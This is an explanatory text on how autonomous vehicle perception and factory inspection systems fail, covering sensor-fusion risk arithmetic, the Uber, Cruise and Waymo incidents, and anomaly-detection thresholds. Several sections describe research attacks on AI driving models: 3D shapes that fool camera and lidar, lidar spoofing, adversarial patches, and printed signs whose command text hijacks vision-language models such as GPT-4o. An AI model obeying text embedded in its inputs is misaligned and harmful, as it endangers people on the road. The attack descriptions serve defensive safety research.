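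The safety argument for fusion is that at least one sensor will usually be right. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object 1 time in a million. Now suppose that 5% of misses have a cause that affects both sensors. With p for the miss rate of each sensor and s for the shared fraction:

chance that both miss = s · p + ((1 − s) · p)²

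The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, and the second adds less than 1 in a million. So a 5% overlap makes joint misses about 50 times as common.

Adding a third sensor with the same miss rate would reduce independent joint misses to 1 in a billion, but if the shared cause affects all three sensors, the total joint miss rate stays at about 1 in 20,000. This rate is also very hard to measure, because seeing ten joint misses would take about 200,000 encounters with objects, and the tester has to know what was really there each time.

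The calculation assumes that the car reacts when either sensor reports an object. With this rule, a ghost in the lidar data can stop the car even if the camera shows an empty road. If the car reacted only when both sensors agreed, the ghost would have no effect, but the car would miss about 1 real object in 500. Makers can choose a rule in between, such as having the car slow down when the sensors disagree.

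Lidar spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position, which it estimates by matching new scans against earlier ones or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) showed this on a robot, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to places with many landmarks, such as city streets. Fusion works best when the sensors have little in common, and the defence in *D-SLAMSpoof* checks the lidar against inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion and don't respond to a laser at the roadside. This defence detected the attacks and reduced the position error.

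Sato and colleagues consider current sensor fusion far from sufficient to defend against spoofing, partly because researchers have also found attacks on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. But their crash test does not show that fusion fails, because the vehicle relied on lidar to detect objects. Attacking every sensor would also be harder, because the separate attacks would have to work at the same moment.

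### A traffic cone that both sensors missed

A single object that fools both sensors avoids the timing problem. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) were the first to show this for driving, in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They slightly changed the shapes of ordinary objects, including a traffic cone that ended up looking a little worn or broken. Changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the lidar points, so both sensors can miss it. In the formula above, the attack raises s from 5% to nearly 100%.

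The researchers assumed full knowledge of the car's perception models and tested those in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. When they digitally inserted the objects into 100 recorded road scenes, both sensors missed them more than 91% of the time. Random changes of similar size worked in only 8% of scenes, so most of the effect came from the optimised shape.

In a simulator, an Apollo car driving at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, but stopped in all 100 runs with a normal cone. Both the camera model and the lidar model missed the altered cone in every frame, so the fusion step had no detections of it to combine.

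The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues drove a real vehicle around an altered 3D-printed cube, 75 centimetres wide, and the lidar model detected it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a normal cube. They tested only lidar this way because they lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera. They tested both sensors together on a miniature road in the laboratory, using a cone less than a sixth of full size. Both sensors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected a normal cone at 19. All the positions were equivalent to only 3 to 3.5 metres away on a real road.

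The 100% crash rate comes from simulation, and nobody in the study drove a complete self-driving car towards the cone. The models are also several years old, and the team tested only systems that use hand-written rules to merge camera and lidar results. The experiment still refutes the assumption that an attacker can't fool camera and lidar at the same time. It doesn't give a value of s for ordinary traffic, where nobody is designing objects to be invisible.

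### Models that go straight from sensors to driving

An end-to-end driving model takes in sensor data and outputs a path or a manoeuvre, without separate programs for detection, tracking and planning. Some are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, such as "brake" or "continue". Their developers hope that general knowledge will help a car in situations missing from its training data.

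An end-to-end driving model may not produce a separate list of objects for another program to check. Unless the maker adds independent checks, an error in the model can then more directly become an error in the whole system.

Much of the evidence on these models comes from open-loop tests, in which the model responds to recorded data and its decisions don't change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, its decisions move a simulated or real vehicle, so an error can grow or correct itself. *ReasonBreak* (2026) uses both kinds of test to study corrupted text inputs to a reasoning driving model. In the open-loop tests, the attacker can try many corruptions and keep the most harmful one, which gives an upper bound on the damage. In the closed-loop tests, the model gets one random corruption at each step.

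*Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test printable patches on planners that generate possible paths and score them. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. Time to collision is how long the car has before it hits something if nothing changes course, so a low value indicates a near miss rather than a crash. *AD²* (2026) ran closed-loop simulations with interference in the camera signal and found that disturbing only some frames made driving significantly worse.

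Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put patterned posters into a driving simulator. One was on a bus shelter next to a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and the other was on a billboard by a motorway with a concrete barrier along its right side. Three vision-language driving models recommended the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating at the crossing or turning towards the barrier, in about three quarters of frames. The wrong answers came in runs of six to eight frames on average, or three to four seconds, which is too long for a filter that ignores brief glitches to catch. But each poster took about 6,000 queries to make, far more than an attacker could put to a passing robotaxi.

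### Signs that give orders

Vision-language models can also process text in images, so an attacker may not need a special pattern to mislead one. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a study of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text in the image lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments with printed commands described at the end of the previous section. The researchers used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the smaller InternVL2.5, both general-purpose models with no special driving training. The 81.8% success rate for driving comes from recorded street photographs with a sign added digitally, rather than from simulated drives. For the small robotic vehicle, the researchers printed the signs and placed them on or beside an obstacle, so the correct answer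 was to stop.

| Study and setting | Model | Unsafe output without attack | Unsafe output with attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fernandez and colleagues, driving simulator | Three driving models | 4–6% | 74–76% |
| Burbano and colleagues, new street photographs | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Burbano and colleagues, new street photographs | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Burbano and colleagues, small robotic vehicle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88–93% |
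| Burbano and colleagues, small robotic vehicle | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 42–54% |

On street photographs, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's preferred answer a third of the time even without a sign, so adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was much easier to mislead with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading of text. If they are right, a more capable model isn't necessarily safer against this attack.

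Whether a sign worked depended on its wording and colours. GPT-4o still stopped for pedestrians when a sign read "Go Onward", and a sign reading "Proceed" worked in one colour scheme but not in another. The team had to search for wording and appearance that worked across many images. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so passers-by might not understand them.

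UC Santa Cruz's own account of the work, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), warns that self-driving cars may be vulnerable. The concern is reasonable for future designs, but none of these experiments on end-to-end and language-based driving models used a car on sale or a working robotaxi. The tests with printed commands also relied on a general-purpose model alone to choose the action, whereas a commercial system could use a language model only for advice and let a separate program brake for anything in the way.

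Telling the model to ignore all text would block the attack but make the car worse at driving. A car has to follow road workers who hold up handwritten signs or wave traffic past red lights, even though it can't check who they are. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model should instead judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. GPT-4o failed to do this in the hallway test.

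## Road conditions the designers did not foresee

The altered signs and false laser pulses described so far worked mostly in experiments. The errors that have injured people on public roads, or taken whole fleets off them, arose without an attacker, for example when a road crew put out cones or a school bus stopped to pick up children. Designers know about cones and school buses and write software for both, so the unforeseen part is usually narrower, such as an odd layout of cones or an interaction between two pieces of software that had each worked well before.

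### Two crashes with pedestrians

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in its 2019 report. The car was doing 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next. It therefore kept treating her as standing still, or as moving along the neighbouring lane, while she walked steadily into the car's path. The design also made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

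The software identified the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking because it was worried about false alarms. It also kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever its own system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car could have braked in time. Uber allowed its system to brake at up to 7 m/s², and at that rate a car travelling at 44 mph (19.7 m/s) stops in 19.7² / (2 × 7), or about 28 metres. At full speed it covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so it had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before reaching her. The sensors had detected her about four seconds before that point. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at a phone. It listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors.

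On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, whom Cruise's lawyers hired to find the cause, concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. Cruise's designers had foreseen the hazard of a car stopped in a live lane, but not that someone might be under the car, so the fallback intended to be safe caused some of her injuries.

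Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, and said Cruise had at first not shown officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and never restarted its driverless service. It later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal vehicle safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal case, all because of how it had reported the crash.

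Those penalties total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so one can't attribute the whole loss to the crash. But the lost permit and the following year without paying passengers certainly cost Cruise far more than the fines did.

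### Five recalls of one fleet

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs thousands of driverless taxis in the United States. It has not had a crash like Cruise's, but it has published much more about its smaller errors, because US law requires manufacturers to describe any safety defects they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Five of its recalls since December 2025 involved situations the cars handled badly although no part had broken.

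| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Defect | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Moves off while a school bus is still loading | New software, installed by 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows but doesn't stop for a flooded lane | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones | New software, installed by 29 June 2026 |
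| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy |
| Manual traffic control | November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandles directions from police | New software, installed by 6 November 2026 |

These are largely the same cars, recalled repeatedly as the fleet grew, so adding up the column would count most of them several times.

### A new prediction method and an old rule

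Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and must stay stopped until the bus stops signalling. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for school buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which Waymo defines to include public buses and school buses. These features had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority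 vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

This can happen without anyone changing the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule makes a car move when its software estimates a more than 50% chance that it is blocking a bus that is about to pull out. The old prediction method puts that chance at 20% for a bus that is loading children, so the car waits. The new method, which is better at anticipating when parked vehicles will pull out, puts it at 60% for the same bus, so the car moves. The new method may be more accurate over all the vehicles the car meets, and it may pass every prediction test, but engineers chose the 50% threshold based on the old method's estimates.

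Engineers call this a regression, meaning a change that breaks something that used to work. The update also exposed a second flaw, in the order of priorities. A car should stay stopped while a school bus's stop arm is out, even if it is in the bus's way, so the rule about stopping should always have outranked the rule about blocking. Nobody had reason to notice the wrong ranking while the predictions rarely triggered the blocking rule at a school bus. Waymo's repair ranked staying stopped above getting out of the way.

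The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, citing media reports in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release the fix before the next regular update, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

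Eight weeks passed between the first known error and the repair of the last affected car. Waymo attributes 12 known traffic tickets to this defect, the last dated 14 November, when it was already installing the new software across its fleet. The company decided on a recall only on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and filed it on 10 December. By then, every affected car had been running the new software for three weeks.

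### School buses after the fix

The incidents continued after November. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had counted 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses by late January 2026. Cameras on the buses had recorded the 23 cases. A district spokesperson said that violations had continued after the recall. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children travel to and from school.

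*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes one of the later cases, which had a different cause. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus on the other side of a road with two lanes each way and a turning lane. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

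In this case, the car's first response was right, and it had a suitable safeguard for when it was unsure, which was to ask a remote assistant. But the assistant wrongly told it that the bus wasn't signalling. A rule that ranks stopping above making way doesn't help once the car has been given that answer, so the new software may have worked exactly as Waymo designed it and still not have prevented this violation. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Their drivers were evidently confused too, or didn't care, and the remote assistant may have had only a limited view of the scene. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

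On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. The agency had collected "a large number" of reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and most of the incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the repair was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

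That majority doesn't by itself show that the repair failed, because the later period was much longer. The cars ran the faulty release widely for about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the end of the repair and the start of the query. NHTSA's announcement doesn't include the total number of incidents, so the rates are unknown. If, hypothetically, there were 20 incidents before the repair and 30 after it, 60% would fall in the later period. But the rate would have dropped from 10 a month to fewer than 4, counting only the roughly eight months of school in the later period. The fleet also grew over the year, so the rate per car would have fallen further.

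Even on that generous reading, the repair was incomplete because it removed one reason the car might pass a school bus and left others. The recall report covered a single chain of events, but whether the car breaks the law or endangers children crossing the road depends on what it does, whatever the reason.

Waymo responds that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If so, changes made over the winter may have worked better than the November repair, since the period includes several months of school. But citations are an imperfect measure, because the first event Waymo identified, on 22 September, didn't lead to one.

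### Ramp signs and cones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again.

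These 13 entries are all in the version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo filed on 2 July. The report gives the number of recalled vehicles as 3,871, as did NHTSA (2026) when it acknowledged the recall. All the recalled vehicles ran Waymo's fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a driver.

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the signs. The crews had planned these closures in advance, so a car with an up-to-date map would not have needed to read the signs. Waymo says the software in the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told a reporter that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026).

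The "and/or" makes sense, because the two causes can act together. Many planners compare possible paths by adding up penalties. With one penalty for entering a closed lane and one for coming too close to another hazard, such as a lorry cutting in, the sum is:

cost of a path = w₁ · c + w₂ · h

Here c is the software's confidence that the path enters a closed lane, h is how dangerous the other hazard would be on that path, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set their relative priority. The planner picks the path with the lowest cost. Waymo has not published its planner, so the values below are invented.

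| | Stay in lane (c = 0, h = 0.8) | Drive between the cones (h = 0.1) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ = 5, w₂ = 10, sure of the closure (c = 1) | 8 | 6 | Between the cones |
| w₁ = 10, w₂ = 10, sure of the closure (c = 1) | 8 | 11 | Stay in lane |
| w₁ = 10, w₂ = 10, unsure of the closure (c = 0.5) | 8 | 6 | Between the cones |

In the first row, the software recognises the closure perfectly, but the car drives into it because the priorities are wrong. Doubling w₁ corrects that. But if half the cones are missing or hidden by a van, c drops to 0.5 and the car makes the same mistake even with the corrected weights. Engineers could raise w₁ further, to 20 for instance, which would keep the car in its lane in this case, but also when the lorry really is about to hit it and the "closure" is a single stray cone.

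Engineers therefore have to work on both parts to repair the behaviour. Waymo's June software improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which reduces the harm if the first two changes fail. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one.

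The 13 entries fell on only three days, and on 18 May alone seven cars made the same kind of error. Such clustering is to be expected from cars that share their software, whereas when a human driver misreads a line of cones, the driver behind has a fair chance of reading it correctly.

### Back in the construction zones

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

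Those were the first new entries to attract much attention, but there had been others before them. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) found that the recall documents Waymo filed later in November list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
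| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Freeway restrictions, then better handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway restrictions, a recall and new software |
| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | A state ban, a nationwide pause and another recall |

The 13 entries in spring fell within 38 days and the 11 in autumn within 40. These similar rates are only weak evidence that the repair had no effect, because the fleet was larger in autumn and nobody outside Waymo knows how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they passed correctly. The autumn recall also covers "closed freeway lanes", which may be a broader category than construction zones.

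The cause of the autumn entries isn't public either. The June software may have handled the layouts from Phoenix and the Bay Area but failed on others, in which case Waymo would need more varied examples of closures. A later release may instead have undone part of the repair, a regression like the one at the school buses. That would point to a gap in how Waymo tests each new release against old failures. Some of the cars may also have had different software, since the June recall covered only the fifth-generation system and the November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations.

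A day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars slow all the traffic behind them. Rivers writes that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes the video, in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

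California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them. He added that the new incidents had come after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. The DMV seems to have given the failure of these measures as much weight as the incidents themselves.

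Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, including outside the state's jurisdiction. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered them in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars continue to carry passengers on ordinary streets, and Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. To get its permit back in full, Waymo must show the DMV that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timetable.

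### Keeping the cars away from the hazard

Waymo does not yet have a software remedy for closed lanes, so it has narrowed its cars' operational design domain to exclude freeways. It took a similar step after an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going. Waymo told the regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

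As far as the filing shows, the model's output was right but the system's action was wrong, so better detection would not have prevented this error. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle and a common response to uncertainty of any kind. It isn't enough for deep water, because a car that enters slowly can still lose control.

Waymo applied the interim repair on the day of the event, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The software repairs took longer, at eight weeks from the first known event for school buses and six weeks from the Bay Area entries for construction zones. Restricting where and when the cars drive is quicker because the engineers don't need to understand the error fully.

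This approach works only if someone can predict where the hazard will be. Weather forecasts and road authorities' schedules give some warning of floods and planned closures, but police traffic breaks are unscheduled. To avoid them, Waymo had to stop driving on freeways entirely, including the miles its cars drove well. A restriction can also outlast its purpose. When NHTSA acknowledged the flood recall, a final remedy was still in development, and the agency told Waymo to file an amended report once it had one.

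### When no collision follows

In the school bus filing, Waymo wrote that "no collisions occurred related to this behavior" and that the sensors and software for avoiding people had kept working as the cars passed the buses. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events either. A spokesperson called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. Waymo also says that, overall, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

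The claim about collisions holds for the school bus and closed-lane recalls in the table, but not for the one on manual traffic control, which Waymo filed after a collision, as Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car had been following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car seems to have stopped following the signal when it lost sight of the officer.

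Some commercial cars keep road signs in memory, and a similar memory would help here. But an officer's order is harder to store safely, because the officer may cancel it with a wave that the car doesn't detect. The car will drive into the junction if it drops the order too early, or block the junction if it keeps the order too long.

A Waymo car also struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened a separate investigation. NHTSA mentions no school bus or lane closure in its description, so the crash doesn't contradict Waymo's statement about the recalled defects. It shows how quickly a child can appear in front of a car near a school, which is the reason for stopping at school buses.

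Waymo reported 24 entries into construction zones, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn, and none led to a collision. If each entry had carried a 12% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none, since 0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05. This record is enough to rule out very high risks, such as one collision in every three entries, but not a risk of one in ten. Several cars entered on the same day, perhaps through the same gap and past the same empty stretch of road, so the 24 entries provide less information than 24 independent ones would. A collision with a road worker at freeway speed would probably be fatal, so even a 1% chance of a collision per entry would make the DMV's order reasonable.

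Errors that cause no collisions can also cause losses. Waymo has for now lost its freeway service in all five areas that had it, and passengers there face slower trips on ordinary streets. Its engineers have repaired some of the same behaviour twice. Two federal agencies are investigating how its cars behave around school buses. The recalls were cheap by the standards of the car industry because Waymo owns every affected car and updates the software itself, so it had no owners to notify and no dealers to pay.

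### A jury puts a price on a crash

A court can set the cost much higher for a crash with victims. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

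The plaintiffs argued in part that Tesla had designed Autopilot mainly for motorways without crossing traffic (its operational design domain), but let drivers switch it on elsewhere and advertised it in a way that encouraged too much trust. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he admitted that he wasn't watching the road.

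The jury put two thirds of the blame on McGee and one third on Tesla. It set the victims' compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. More than four fifths of that total therefore reflects the jury's view of Tesla's conduct rather than the harm to the victims. The total is also more than 100 times what Cruise paid in penalties.

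One verdict is a poor guide to the average cost of a crash. Most claims settle for undisclosed amounts, and the cases that reach a jury tend to have the worst facts. Tesla's position also differed from that of a robotaxi company, which has no inattentive driver to share the blame. The two thirds that the jury assigned to McGee would then have to fall on someone else, most obviously the company that runs the car.

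Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. It first asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused in February 2026. Her ruling left the full $243 million in place, and Tesla could then reduce it only on appeal.

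## Defect inspection by camera

A factory can estimate in advance what its inspection errors will cost, whereas a court or regulator sets the cost of a vehicle's error after a crash. The factory can do this because a camera inspects thousands of parts a day and can make only two kinds of error on each, passing a defective part (an escape) or rejecting a good one (a false reject). But the estimate depends on error rates measured in tests, and replacing a lamp can change those rates.

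### From a score to a decision

Some inspection models learn from labelled pictures of defects, which are hard to collect because defects are rare. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, note that the defect rate in mass production can easily fall below 1%. They tested 14 detection methods on simulated data and found that the number of faulty examples mattered much more than the number of good ones. Methods that use no labels did best with fewer than 20 faulty examples, while methods that learn from labelled faults improved sharply at around 30 to 50 faulty examples.

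An anomaly detector avoids the shortage of defect images by learning only from good parts. A well-known one, PatchCore, divides each image into small patches and uses a neural network to describe each patch as a list of numbers. It stores the lists from good parts. When a new part arrives, it measures how far each patch's list is from the most similar stored one, and the part's score is roughly the largest of these distances. A scratch gets a high score because nothing in the store resembles it, and so does a harmless reflection that wasn't there when the engineers photographed the good parts.

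A threshold turns the score into a decision. Let p be the probability that a part with a given score is defective, c_FR the cost of a false reject and c_E the cost of an escape. Rejecting the part costs (1 − p) · c_FR on average, and passing it costs p · c_E. Rejecting is cheaper when (1 − p) · c_FR < p · c_E, which rearranges to:

reject when p > c_FR / (c_FR + c_E)

If rejecting a good part costs 5 euros and passing a defective one costs 500, the factory should reject any part whose probability of being defective is above 5/505, or just under 1%. It should therefore reject even a part that is 98% likely to be good.

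An anomaly score is a distance rather than a probability, so using the rule takes one more step. Let π be the share of all parts that are defective. By Bayes' rule, the condition becomes:

(frequency of the score among defective parts) / (frequency among good parts) > ((1 − π) / π) · (c_FR / c_E)

With π at 0.5%, the right-hand side is 199 × 0.01, or about 2, so the factory should reject parts whose scores are at least twice as common among defective parts as among good ones. If a worn tool raises the defect rate to 2%, the right-hand side drops to about 0.5, so the best threshold changes even though the camera and the model are the same.

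The two costs also depend on what happens to the part next. Wheat and colleagues contrast two lines. In one, parts that pass inspection leave the factory directly, so missed defects matter most. In the other, a second inspection can still catch missed defects, but rejected parts go to waste.

### One line, 10,000 parts a day

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day and 0.5% of them, or 50, are defective. The inspection system catches 98% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. Each day it misses 1 defective part and rejects 49 defective parts and about 100 good ones. About two thirds of the rejected parts are good, even though the system classifies about 99% of all parts correctly.

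At the prices above, the errors cost about 1,000 euros a day, half from the one escape and half from the false rejects. These prices leave out recalls and line stoppages. If new lighting cuts detection to 80% and the number of false rejects stays the same, ten defective parts escape each day and the daily cost rises to about 5,500 euros.

| | Escapes | False rejects | Correct decisions | Daily cost |
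| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original lighting | 1 | 100 | 99.0% | €1,000 |
| New lighting | 10 | 100 | 98.9% | €5,500 |
| No inspection, every part passes | 50 | 0 | 99.5% | €25,000 |

The share of correct decisions barely changes when the lighting changes, and it is highest with no inspection at all. Counting rejected parts doesn't help much either, because the drop from 149 to 140 is smaller than the chance day-to-day variation of about 12. The factory may not learn of the problem until customers complain.

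If the factory notices that the system is catching fewer defects, it can lower the threshold until the system catches 98% again, though the system will then also reject more good parts. This would be worth doing as long as the system rejected fewer than about 1,000 good parts a day.

### Marks that the standards allow

A visible mark isn't always a defect. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system that Bosch uses in series production in India to inspect fuel injector needles. It rotates each needle and photographs the shaft and the "seat", which includes the tip and the sealing line, from 18 angles each. In a test on 380 needles, when the system rejected every needle with a mark detected in any seat image, it caught all 104 defective needles but also rejected 57.6% of the good ones.

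The team then added ten rules taken from the plant's existing quality standards. In most of the lower seat region, for example, a mark of up to 28 by 28 pixels is acceptable. Near the sealing line, a mark must be smaller than 18 by 18 pixels, and a second one means rejection. Applying these rules to the outputs of the same models cut false rejects to 10.9%, and the system still caught all 104 defective needles.

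On single test images, the seat model found only 37% of the defects that people had marked. But a defect needs to be detected in only one view. If it is visible from eight angles and the views are independent, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.63⁸, or about 97%. The extra views also give the model more chances to report harmless features as defects, which helps to explain the 57.6%.

Catching all 104 defective needles is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the system will never miss one. A system that misses 3% of defective needles would still have about a 4% chance of catching all 104.

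The rules also depend on the camera staying in place. Krishnaraj and Chopade converted millimetres to pixels with a calibration target at a fixed distance, and they acknowledge that the system's performance relies on stable optical conditions. If the mount slipped and everything looked 10% smaller, a 30-pixel mark, which the rules should count as a defect, would measure 27 pixels and pass.

### When the lamp or the product changes

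For years, researchers compared anomaly detectors on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and textures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random defective part a higher score than a random good one. Random guessing would get 50% and a perfect model 100%. By 2025 the best models scored close to 100%, so Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) released a harder collection in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*. It contains photographs of eight kinds of products, including transparent and overlapping ones, under several lighting conditions.

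*Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports that a recent detector, trained on each collection, scored 99.7% on the old one and 63.4% on the new one. If the scores it gives to good and defective parts follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 98% of defects would reject about 3% of good parts at the 99.7% level. At 63.4%, it would reject about 94% of them, making the inspection useless on a production line.

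Most of this drop seems to come from harder products rather than from the lighting. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SPARC* that gaps between benchmark scores reflect differences in products, defects and overall difficulty as well as changed conditions. Liang and Osorio Rivera's own breakdown supports the warning, since their detector scored only 68.2% on the new collection even under regular lighting. Underexposed images lowered that score by 4.0 points and overexposed ones raised it by 1.1, but each comparison used only 4 to 12 good images per product, so small differences mean little.

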